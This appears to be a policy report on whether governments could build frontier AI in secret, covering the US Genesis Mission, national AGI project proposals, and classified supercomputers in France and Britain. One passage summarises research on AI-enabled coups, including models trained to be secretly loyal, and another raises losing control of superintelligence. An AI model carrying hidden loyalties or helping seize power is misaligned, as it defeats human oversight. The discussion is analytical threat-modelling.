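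The claim about urgency has some merit. Within eight months of the order, the department had listed its challenges, judged thousands of proposals and chosen 278 projects, which is fast for a federal research agency. The claim about scale is much weaker. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, more than $30 billion in today's money, and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Genesis has more than $5 billion in federal commitments, an uncertain share of which is relabeled existing funding, and spreads the money over fields from chronic disease to the power grid.

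Genesis is also organized differently from the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project had one product, and the Army controlled the sites, the staff and the information. Few workers knew what they were making, and only a handful of members of Congress knew what they were funding. Genesis has no single product. Its consortium had more than 340 members by July 2026, including 157 companies and 142 universities, and it holds public summits. The department's Los Alamos and Oak Ridge laboratories began as Manhattan Project sites and can still keep work secret, but most of Genesis does not require secrecy.

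### Whether Genesis is building a frontier model

Some of the program's announcements read as if it were building frontier models. DBTA reported that Nvidia described scientists using the Argonne machines to "develop and train new frontier models" and reasoning models for open science. The consortium for shared AI tools is working on models that combine text with other kinds of data, and on systems that keep learning after their initial training. In August 2026 the Department of Energy invited applications to a Genesis Open Models Initiative, according to the news list on its page *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

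Solstice would be far larger than needed for a model that predicts how one material behaves. Its 100,000 Rubin GPUs could pretrain a large general model. Los Alamos has also described part of its Mission supercomputer as suited to training very large models.

Gil has described the plan quite differently. In a conversation that Nvidia published in December 2026, he said the laboratories would adapt existing models with their own data and specialist knowledge rather than build leading models independently, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). He expects the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers to get about three-quarters of their AI output from open models, to keep costs down.

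The rest of the program fits that description. Its stated targets include a reliable quantum computer by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). None of these is a general-purpose model. The order calls for field-specific models, the grants are too small to fund pretraining, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are donating access to their own products. The companies would be unlikely to do this if the department were about to compete with them.

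Gil's account deserves more weight than Nvidia's because he runs the program and spoke more recently, while Nvidia, which used the phrase "frontier models," sells the chips. Genesis is mainly a program to build scientific tools on models that others have made. But adapting an open model can mean anything from a few hours of fine-tuning to months of further pretraining on enormous scientific datasets, and Solstice would be big enough for the latter. The department could end up with a strong general model without having set out to pretrain one from scratch.

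Such a project would be difficult to keep secret on Solstice, because researchers across the country expect to use the machine, and Nvidia and Oracle will know how it is running. The department could move Solstice to a classified network, as Los Alamos did with Venado, but open users would lose access and the companies might lose their share of the machine. A project on Mission could be hidden as easily as one on El Capitan, and neither the NNSA nor Los Alamos has announced how many GPUs Mission will have.

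## Proposals for a government project to build advanced AI

The Genesis Mission mostly adapts models that companies have already built, but since 2024 several people have proposed or predicted a much larger government effort to build AI more capable than any company's. These proposals often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, and superintelligence, which is AI that greatly surpasses people. The US government has not adopted any of the proposals, but they show what a state might want to hide if it tried to build such a system. Their critics have analyzed the harm the secrecy could cause.

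### The proposals

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects officials to act late and then very quickly, as they did in response to Covid in 2020. The trigger might be an AI that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading companies. In his scenario, those companies then agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

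Aschenbrenner expects the government to work with the AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than take them over outright. He suggests a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers. He admits that this would give private companies an unusually large role in such a dangerous technology, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. Once the emergency has passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

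In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended a government project to build advanced AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), a critique of nuclear analogies, quotes the commission's call for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, rather than set up an Army laboratory. It also wanted the defense secretary to give the project a DX rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which defense orders suppliers must fill first. The commission did not describe a site, a level of secrecy or who would control the finished model. A DX rating would make it hard to hide the project altogether, because every supplier that had to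 put the project's orders first would know about them.

In April 2025 Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run the consulting firm Gladstone AI, published *America's Superintelligence Project*. They focused more on whether the United States could protect such a project than on who should own it, and concluded that the country could not yet protect one. By their account, an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for six months or more. Many replacement parts come from China, which could delay their delivery. The brothers argue that data centers have to be designed for security from the start, because protections added later would leave too many gaps.

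| | Owner | Site | Secrecy | What happens to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Joint venture under government direction | Secure facility, location not specified | Research and weights secret; Congress involved | They merge their AGI efforts and later sell civilian products |
| Review Commission, 2024 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | They stay private and receive federal contracts and priority supplies |
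| Gladstone AI, 2025 | Secondary to security | Data centers built to resist spies and saboteurs | High | They accept much stricter security |

By 2026 the debate had turned to outright state ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He objects to private power, so a secret government project would give him the public ownership he wants without the accountability. Adam Thierer had already rejected such ideas in June, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thierer argues that every major communications technology prompts calls for central management or public ownership, and that AI is the latest case.

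In the Manhattan Project, the government controlled the research from early on. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, observes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that the people, intellectual property and investment behind AI are mostly in private companies, and he thinks it is too late for governments to monopolize the technology. Money might not be the main obstacle, since the research group Epoch AI has estimated that a national project could afford a training run far larger than any company's at the time. But a government starting now would have to persuade or compel the companies to share what they know.

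### What the Manhattan Project hid, and from whom

Officials like to compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which the department called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised that the United States would win. They use the comparison mostly to convey urgency, as the Genesis order did. The original project's secrecy is at least as relevant to a secret AI program, and it kept information from some people much more effectively than from others.

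Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, and that a future project should not repeat this. That is roughly right, though Henry Wallace, vice president until January 1945, had sat on the small group that advised Roosevelt on the bomb in 1941. His successor, Harry Truman, was not told. As a senator investigating military waste in 1943, Truman had asked about an enormous plant in Washington State, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, persuaded him to drop the question. Stimson gave him a full briefing on April 25, 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. The Army hid the project's money in general budget lines until 1944, when it needed so much more that officials briefed about seven congressional leaders. Those leaders got the funds approved without telling their colleagues what the money was for.

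The public could see the project but did not know its purpose. Tens of thousands of people moved to Oak Ridge, a town that the Army built and fenced off. The government asked editors not to print anything about atomic energy, and they usually complied. But in March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran an article about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico run by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, though its guesses about the work there were wrong. In the same month, *Astounding Science Fiction* published a story about a uranium bomb. The author had relied on published physics, and the story was accurate enough to prompt an investigation by military intelligence.

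The Soviet Union learned far more about the atomic bomb project than the American public did. By late 1941, before the American project was properly under way, Soviet spies in Britain had obtained a secret British report on the feasibility of a bomb. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that they were working on a weapon. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, later gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it.

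The United States thus kept the bomb secret from Germany, Japan and most of Congress, but not from the Soviet Union, which became its main rival. This is a poor precedent for an AI project, because voters and legislators would know little while a competent foreign intelligence service might know a great deal. Flyorov's reasoning would also apply more strongly today. If several hundred well-known researchers left their companies, stopped publishing and moved to an unnamed site, rivals could easily guess why.

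### Theft, sabotage and military advantage

Aschenbrenner argues for government secrecy mainly because of the risk of theft. A rival that copied the weights of a superintelligence would have the system itself, and he thinks no private company could defend itself against the full effort of China's intelligence services. He proposes that the government guard the data centers, vet researchers thoroughly, monitor them constantly, have them work in rooms approved for the most sensitive secrets, and restrict their freedom to leave.

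Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, are less sure that a single project would be safer. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they accept that one project could spend more on security and would have fewer places to guard, but they argue that it would also be a much more valuable target on which rival spies could concentrate. The case of Fuchs supports their caution, because he had authorized access after the Americans accepted a British assurance that he was trustworthy.

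The risk of theft justifies guarding the model weights and training methods, but it does not require hiding the project itself. An announced project could keep them secret, as Livermore does with its warhead calculations on El Capitan. It could also recruit security staff and ask Congress for money without a cover story.

Preventing sabotage is a better reason to hide a project's location. An attacker who does not know which data center is training the model has to watch or damage many of them. But this advantage may not last long, because a large data center is hard to hide. Gladstone AI therefore emphasizes the physical and supply-chain defenses that a project would need even after rivals found it.

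Some strategists argue that rivals should be able to find each other's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage, at first through covert cyberattacks, any attempt to gain a decisive lead in AI. Such a threat only works if each state can see roughly what the others are building. A hidden project would weaken it, and a state that suspected one might attack the wrong target or act too early. Aschenbrenner would reply that the United States should not leave its most important defense project open to attack. The dispute depends largely on whether deterrence between AI powers could ever be as stable as deterrence between nuclear powers, and there is no evidence from an actual case.

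Aschenbrenner's military argument for secrecy is that a lead of months could decide a war between a country with superintelligence and one without it, so a rival should not learn how far the project has progressed or what weapons it might produce. The nuclear record offers some support for this secrecy, since Japan had no warning of what the bomb could do, but less support for the idea of a lasting lead. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* includes the "brief period" of American nuclear monopoly among the historical lessons that people apply to superintelligence. The monopoly lasted four years, during which the Soviet Union took control of much of Eastern Europe. A secret capability also deters nobody until its owner reveals it, so a government that wanted to influence its rivals would eventually have to reveal part of the secret.

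### Whether a project would provoke a race

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. Supporters of a national project assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. If so, a rival that saw itself losing would have a strong reason to attack before the winner finished. A close race would also push both sides to skip safety work, making them more likely to lose control of the system. A government that won would hold so much power that its own democracy might not survive. Each of these dangers grows with the advantage that superintelligence would give.

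Katzke and Futerman therefore treat the situation as a trust dilemma, where many people assume a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises are worthless. In a trust dilemma, each side's best outcome is for both to hold back, and it races only if it expects the other to race. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state values the outcomes as follows:

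- both hold back: 3
- it races while the other holds back: 2
- both race: 1
- it holds back while the other races: 0

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so holding back is better when p exceeds 50 percent. If losing the race would be a catastrophe, worth −3 instead of 0, holding back is worth 6p − 3 and is better only when p exceeds 80 percent. The supporters' own assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage therefore also makes cooperation harder, because each side needs to be much more confident that the other will hold back.

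Aschenbrenner disagrees about the value of winning. He thinks a project with a clear lead could use part of it to slow down and solve safety problems, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own efforts. If he is right, being the only one to race is worth more than mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma after all. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a rational rival would wait while the leader slowed down. Their argument is stronger the harder it would be for even a careful government to control superintelligence before its lead ran out.

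Secret computing lowers p, so it affects this argument whichever side is right. A state that has run secret workloads on public machines for decades can't easily prove that it is holding back. Publishing the size of its machines would only partly reassure a rival. To reassure the rival further, the state would have to let inspectors see the work itself.

The Manhattan Project began as a race against a German program that turned out to be far behind. Common Dreams, arguing against an AI version of the project, notes that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the project was fully under way. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to a bomb, yet the work continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos for that reason. As the project's defenders usually point out, its founders could not have known this in 1941, because each side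 kept its program secret from the other.

### Who would control the finished system

Aschenbrenner considers private control the greater danger. He argues that a chief executive who alone controlled a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that the special structures AI companies set up to govern themselves failed the first time they were tested. He compares relying on several companies to controlling nuclear weapons by giving each company its own arsenal, which nobody proposes. He would rather rely on the armed forces, which answer to elected leaders under laws and customs that have lasted for centuries.

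Gibbons agrees that company leaders hold a worrying amount of power. She compares them with the US president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because both can alone make decisions that might harm millions of people. The comparison also points to a weakness in the case for a government project, which could put the president in charge of advanced AI as well as nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with that power. Gibbons instead concludes from the comparison that the government needs more time and room to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

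Hadshar and Davidson think that concentration of power is the strongest argument against merging Western projects into one. Several projects can expose each other's abuses, compete for customers and staff, and keep any one of them from gaining overwhelming power. They treat the number of projects and their ownership as separate questions, since a government could run two laboratories and a private monopoly would be as worrying as a public one. Their conclusion is tentative, partly because a merger would also end the race among American companies, which they consider a benefit.

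Another Forethought paper, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a small group might seize power with advanced AI. Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could replace some of them. Leaders with exclusive access to the best systems might also use them to plan and to hack their opponents, and someone could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person. The paper recommends giving several institutions access to the same capabilities and having independent auditors look for hidden loyalties. Both measures would be hard to adopt in a secret project.

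Aschenbrenner's safeguard is for the Senate to confirm the project's most senior officials. Senators could do that if only the project's work were secret, but if its existence were secret too, they could hardly do it except by confirming people to other posts as cover. His proposal is therefore closer to the weapons laboratories than to the Manhattan Project, despite the name. It also does not solve the problem Senator Rockefeller raised in 2003, of judging a secret technical program without expert advisers.

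### Outside checks and recruitment

Researchers outside the AI companies find many faults by testing released models, and the results they publish can embarrass a company into fixing them. A secret project would lose this outside testing and miss the faults that come to light because large numbers of people use a product. Its staff would also have fewer ways to object. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the Manhattan Project, collected about 70 scientists' signatures on a petition about the use of the bomb. He had to send it through official channels, and it did not reach Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

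The weapons laboratories have a partial answer to this objection. Livermore was founded in 1952 as a competitor to Los Alamos, and each laboratory's designers now review the other's warheads without publishing anything. A secret AI project could likewise appoint reviewers with clearances and let them report to Congress. But this check requires a second group with its own experts and computers. If the government merged the leading companies into one team, as Aschenbrenner expects, it would lose the outside experts best able to find that team's mistakes. He replies that competition between companies is itself a safety problem, because some would always be tempted to cut corners.

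Recruitment might be harder than it was in the 1940s. Researchers who joined would give up publishing and accept surveillance, while private companies pay very large salaries. Most security clearances go to citizens, and much of the field is foreign-born. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Excluding these researchers would slow the project and might send some to rivals.

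The Manhattan Project dealt with the same problem by making exceptions. Enrico Fermi was legally an enemy alien until late 1942, and refugees such as Hans Bethe held senior positions at Los Alamos. These exceptions were essential to the project's success, but they also let in the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs. Many of the scientists had fled Hitler and feared a German bomb, a motive that an AI project could not count on. If Aschenbrenner is right that a shocking event will come first, recruitment might be easier afterward.

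### Where US policy stands

None of the US government's main AI measures of 2026 sets up a project like the ones above. The first, an executive order in June, concerned cybersecurity and the oversight of companies' models. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the government asks companies under the order for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order's text in the Federal Register (2026) makes it US policy to promote AI by "working collaboratively with the private sector." Early access lets officials learn something about the most capable models without paying to build one, though it need not include a copy of the weights.

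On September 29, President Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "artificial intelligence." *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agencies must use "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The new term means whatever US law already defines as AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had until November 28 to draft a new definition for Congress. Stanciuc mentions no money, computers or instruction to train a model.

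The order makes official documents harder to interpret. Aschenbrenner uses "superintelligence" to mean a system much smarter than any human, but a federal agency may now use "super intelligence" for ordinary software, such as a program that sorts its mail. An outsider who found the phrase in a budget request would learn almost nothing about what the agency was building, because the same label could cover an ambitious project or an ordinary one.

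At about the same time, technology executives signed an accord with Trump, which *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats as separate from the order. The accord is voluntary and would in effect let the companies police themselves, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A government about to take over the companies' research would have little reason to ask them for such a promise.

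Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include Emil Michael, who has been moving the Pentagon's classified work from Anthropic's models to other suppliers'. According to Fortune, the task force's job is to coordinate federal policy so that the United States keeps its lead, and to consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and other groups.

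The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. According to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the task force ordered a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Michael will set up a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. The White House said the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. These tasks involve supervising and coordinating companies, and nothing reported about the charter gives the task force chips, a laboratory or authority to train a model.

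Neither the September order nor the task force creates a government effort to build models. The task force could still recommend one, and it would be a natural place to plan it because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA's intelligence work, and Michael deals with the companies that would have to take part. The government would probably not disclose a classified project in these public measures, so they are better evidence of its announced policy than of everything it is doing.

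## France and Britain: classified AI computing outside the United States

France and Britain, the only Western nuclear powers besides the United States, both run classified supercomputers. France also bought one specifically for AI and began publicizing it a year and a half before it opened. Both countries have much smaller budgets than the United States and depend on American companies for AI chips, so they show what a medium-sized state could do in secret.

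### Asgard, a classified machine that France advertised

In a March 2024 speech at the École Polytechnique engineering school, French armed forces minister Lecornu promised that AMIAD, a new defense AI agency, would have the most powerful classified AI supercomputer in Europe (*Ordre du jour*, 2024). Three months later he told an arms fair that other ministries and French defense companies would also have access to the machine, but he refused to give its capacity (C4ISRNET, *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI*, 2024).

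The order went to HPE, the American company that built El Capitan and Venado, and the French telecom company Orange. In October 2024, the ministry announced that the site would be Mont-Valérien, a hilltop fort in Suresnes, just west of Paris (Ministère des Armées, 2024). The machine would have no internet connection, and only French citizens with security clearances would maintain it. The ministry gave a delivery date and a list of users, but did not disclose the number of chips, the speed or the price. The machine's name, Asgard, is an acronym for a "sovereign architecture" for AI in research and defense.

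Asgard's inauguration on September 4, 2025 attracted wide press coverage. The OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, lists nine French news reports. One headline called the computer "secret," although the ministry had been talking about it publicly for 18 months.

The stated purpose is to train and run military AI on data that cannot leave a secure site. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* gives plausible examples, such as recognizing targets in radar images, detecting drones by sound and identifying enemy radio transmitters. The article describes the hardware as a dense cluster of AI chips with fast connections, a description that would fit almost any machine built for training.

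The claim that Asgard is Europe's most powerful is hard to check, because no ranking covers classified AI machines and the phrase "dedicated to AI" may exclude the computers of the French nuclear weapons program. AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, gave a better clue to Asgard's size at a parliamentary hearing in January 2025. He said that retraining a large language model for defense in a more or less reasonable time would take the whole of the "current" computer, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025). He probably meant Asgard, which was then on order.

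Meta reports that pretraining Llama 3 took 1.3 million H100-hours for the version with 8 billion weights and 6.4 million for the version with 70 billion. Finishing in three months, or about 2,200 hours, would take around 600 H100s for the smaller model and 2,900 for the larger. By this rough estimate, Asgard could have anywhere from several hundred to a few thousand H100-equivalents. Rondepierre named neither a model nor a deadline, so the true figure could lie outside that range.

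### The French weapons program

France carried out its last nuclear test in January 1996 and, like the United States, replaced testing with simulation and laboratory experiments. The atomic energy commission (CEA) designs the warheads and runs the program's computers at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. CEA's *Defence computing facilities* describes EXA1, a 35-petaflop machine that has been there since December 2021 and is reserved for defense programs.

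A second phase, EXA1 HE, added 477 nodes built around Nvidia's Grace Hopper, the AI-capable chip used in Venado, according to Digitalisation World's *CEA and Eviden launch Phase 2 of the EXA1 Supercomputer Program*. Nodes of this design normally hold four chips each, so the system would have about 1,900, three-quarters as many as Venado. Digitalisation World also quotes Jacques-Charles Lafoucriere, a program director in the CEA's weapons division, as saying that the system would meet the division's "HPC and AI needs". HPC means high-performance computing, mainly simulation. The AI could be networks that predict simulation results, like Livermore's, but the phrase would also cover a language model.

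French arms companies had shared a classified computer at the same site since 2022, three years before Asgard opened. CEA's *CCMD* lists the machine as having 768 ordinary AMD processors and about 2 petaflops of computing power. It is useful for simulating a missile or an aircraft but has no AI chips.

### Britain's Vulcan and Isambard-AI

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs and maintains British warheads at Aldermaston, west of London. In November 2019 the supercomputer maker Cray, which HPE had just bought, announced that it would supply AWE with a machine called Vulcan. Vulcan was expected to run at more than 7 petaflops and play "an integral role" in the nuclear deterrent, according to HPCwire's *U.K.’s AWE Selects Cray Shasta with AMD CPUs* (2019).

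Cray's chief executive said the design would let AWE run AI alongside its simulations, according to Planet 3DNow!'s *U.K.‘s AWE Selects Cray Shasta to Support Security and Defence Research*. However, the processors in the announcement are AMD EPYC 7542 CPUs. Such chips do about twice as many operations per second at 32 bits as at 64, so Vulcan could reach perhaps 14 petaflops for AI training, about as much as 14 H100s. AWE compared the bids on their cost over five years, so it may have replaced Vulcan by now.

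Britain's large public AI machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 and cost about £225 million. It has 5,448 Grace Hopper chips and reached 216.5 petaflops on the TOP500 test, about 30 times Vulcan's expected speed. For AI training, the ratio is closer to 400. Isambard-AI has more than twice as many AI chips as Venado and about an eighth as many as El Capitan. As with Solstice, moving it to a classified network would cut off the researchers who use it for open work.

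Vulcan is also a poor guide to classified British computing as a whole. The Ministry of Defence has its own systems, and GCHQ, which considered buying an American code-breaking machine in 2012, has more use for language models than a warhead laboratory does. In 2021 the press reported that Britain's intelligence agencies had agreed to store secret material in Amazon's cloud, so an American company would know how much of that cloud they use.

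| | Asgard | EXA1 HE | Vulcan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public before the order | Public | Public before delivery |
| Size | Withheld by the ministry | Chip type and node count public | Processor type and expected speed public |
| Work | Broad purposes public; projects secret | Weapons simulation and some AI; details secret | Support for the deterrent; details secret |
| Results | Secret | Secret | Secret |

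Only Asgard counts as a secret machine, because of its undisclosed size. The two weapons computers follow the same pattern as El Capitan.

### Money, electricity and staff

France has set aside about €2 billion for all defense AI up to 2030. That is roughly €300 million a year, or half a percent of the €57.15 billion the government requested for defense in 2026, according to the Sénat, the upper house of parliament. Rondepierre told the deputies that AMIAD did not control all of it, because the procurement directorate kept the money for programs such as combat drones.

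The cost of an unclassified machine gives an idea of what a classified one might cost. CEA's *EuroHPC JU and the Jules Verne consortium selected Eviden* describes Alice Recoque, a French exascale computer that will cost €554 million over five years. The Sénat puts the 2026 funding of the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, at €549 million in the budget program that covers intelligence. The DGSE could not hide a machine that expensive in its own accounts without cutting much of its other work.

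A machine like Solstice would be harder still. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, 100,000 of them would cost $4 billion, or about €3.4 billion, more than the whole defense AI allocation. France could afford that over several years, but only by delaying ships or aircraft, and the armed forces would notice the delays.

Electricity limits Britain more than France. Microsoft withdrew from a British AI supercomputer project with 23,000 Nvidia chips because the grid could not supply it before the 2030s, according to *Microsoft avait prévu 23 000 GPU NVIDIA pour son supercalculateur* (Legouge, 2026). At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the machine would have drawn about 46 megawatts, about 1.5 times as much as El Capitan. The government could give a defense project priority for a grid connection, but the network operator would know about the project. France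 exported about 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported in 2024, an average surplus of 10 gigawatts. France's difficulty would be getting power to a particular building, especially one in a Paris suburb.

AMIAD had 105 staff at the start of 2025 and aimed to have 300 experts, working on everything from logistics to cyber defense, by the end of 2026. Rondepierre, who had worked at Google DeepMind, said that the agency could not match private salaries but attracted people who wanted to serve their country, and he expected many of them to move on to companies later. That turnover is good for French industry, but in a secret project it would mean a steady stream of former employees who knew what the agency had built.

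### Dependence on American chips

Rondepierre told the deputies that Nvidia had a near-monopoly on GPUs and that the ministry was "obliged" to buy from it through its partners. So Asgard almost certainly runs on Nvidia chips. HPE, an American company, must know how many it delivered, and Nvidia probably does too, but the French ministry withholds Asgard's size from the public.

Washington could learn in several ways how many AI chips France or Britain had bought. It controls exports of advanced AI chips, including many made abroad with American technology, and can require a license or ask a company for its sales records. In practice it has treated both countries as trusted buyers. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have capped chip sales to most countries but exempted 18 allies, including France and Britain. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Chips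 made in Taiwan and assembled into servers in Europe might never pass through American customs, so there might be no license application or export declaration to reveal a purchase. But tens of thousands of chips would be a large order even for Nvidia, and American intelligence agencies would have good reason to ask about it.

France learned about this dependence in the 1960s, when the United States blocked exports of powerful Control Data computers for the French nuclear weapons program. The refusal was one reason for the Plan Calcul, a 1966 program to create a French computer industry. The company it founded later merged into Bull, which builds computers for nuclear weapons work. In March 2026 the state bought Bull from the French company Atos in a deal valuing Bull at up to €404 million, according to AFP's *French state buys nuclear supercomputer firm* (2026). Before the sale, a deputy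 in the Assemblée nationale had complained that the ministry chose HPE and Orange over Atos for its military AI machine.

Owning Bull gives France control over assembly but not over the chips. *Bull fabrique les supercalculateurs qui feront tourner l'IA de demain* (Leroy, 2026) describes an €80 million modernization of Bull's factory in Angers, which makes AI servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Bull also won the contract for Lumi-AI, a European supercomputer that uses AMD's MI430X GPUs (ITPro, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). Alice Recoque uses the same GPUs, though about 70 percent of its components will come from Europe (Lo Nostro, 2025, *France's Eviden to build new supercomputer with AMD in European AI push*).

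A state-owned manufacturer could still help to hide a purchase. Bull orders chips for many customers, so a few thousand for a classified building would not stand out. Nvidia would know how many chips it had sold to Bull, but might not know where each one went. An order large enough to train a frontier model would be harder to hide. The state would also have to repeat the hidden purchase, since Rondepierre expects the machine France was then buying to be obsolete within a few years.

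France may also disclose less about its next machine. The industrial plan for defense AI supercomputers promised in October 2024 would involve the CEA's weapons division and the DGSE, which publicize their work less readily than AMIAD. In June 2026 the government declared defense AI an essential security interest, according to the Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026). European Union law allows member states to withhold information and buy military equipment without the usual open competition to protect their essential security interests.

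Britain depends on the United States for chips and for its Trident missiles, which it draws from a shared American stock. The two countries have also exchanged warhead design information under a 1958 agreement. In the 1970s British governments spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a secret upgrade to the country's submarine-launched missiles. Parliament did not officially learn of it until January 1980, but US officials had known for years because Britain tested the warhead in Nevada. US officials could likewise know more about a British AI project built on Nvidia chips than most members of Parliament do.

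### Adapting Mistral's models

Neither France nor Britain is publicly known to have pretrained a large general-purpose model on a classified machine. There is good evidence that France's approach is instead to fine-tune models. The ministry said in 2024 that it was buying computing power to "train and specialize" models, and "specialize" refers to fine-tuning. Rondepierre's example of retraining a large language model was hypothetical.

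AMIAD has a partnership with Mistral AI, the leading French developer of language models. Rondepierre's policy is to use a company's product if its quality, price and timing are right, and to keep the agency's engineers for other work. Mistral gains a prestigious customer and experience with unusual data, such as satellite images. The ministry uses Mistral's AI to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and help run Pendragon, a unit of military robots, according to *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026).

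Mistral has also published the weights of many of its models, so the ministry can copy them to a computer with no internet connection and train them further on secret data. The ministry then faces the same problem with need-to-know rules as the Pentagon. Rondepierre said France still manages secrets as if they were paper documents locked in safes, with intelligence, equipment and logistics data kept apart at different levels of classification.

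Rondepierre gave one reason to develop pretraining skills, which is that foreign companies might stop releasing open models. The agency wants to be able to work alone if that happens, and he mentioned nuclear deterrence as an area where the state must have its own expertise. But France would not need Asgard to pretrain a general model on public text. AMIAD is a partner in AI Factory France, which is built around open machines such as Jean Zay, according to CNRS's *Jean Zay supercomputer*. The state could train a model there, or pay Mistral to do it, and move the finished weights to Asgard for the secret part of the work. It would have to pretrain on Asgard only if it wanted to hide the model's existence.

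## How large a training run government machines could support

The French, like the Pentagon and the Genesis laboratories, mostly adapt models that others have pretrained. A government that wanted to pretrain its own frontier model would need engineers, data and time, but its computers would limit the size of the run. Anyone can calculate that limit for machines whose chips are publicly known.

### The formula, worked for El Capitan

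The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each chip (FLOP per second) × share of peak speed achieved × length of the run (seconds)

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 MI300A chips in El Capitan, and AMD rates each at 980.6 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, or about 0.98 petaflops. Suppose that the chips achieve 35 percent of that speed and that the run lasts 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Then:

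44,544 × 9.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about twelve times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

The chip count and rated speed are public, but the 35 percent is an assumption, which can be checked against Meta's figures for Llama 3. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 6 FLOP per weight per token. The run took 6.4 million H100-hours, in which the chips could have performed 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations at their peak 16-bit speed, so they achieved about 28 percent of peak. The 35 percent is probably a little generous for Livermore, which would have to synchronize far more chips, using AMD software that fewer developers have tested at that scale.

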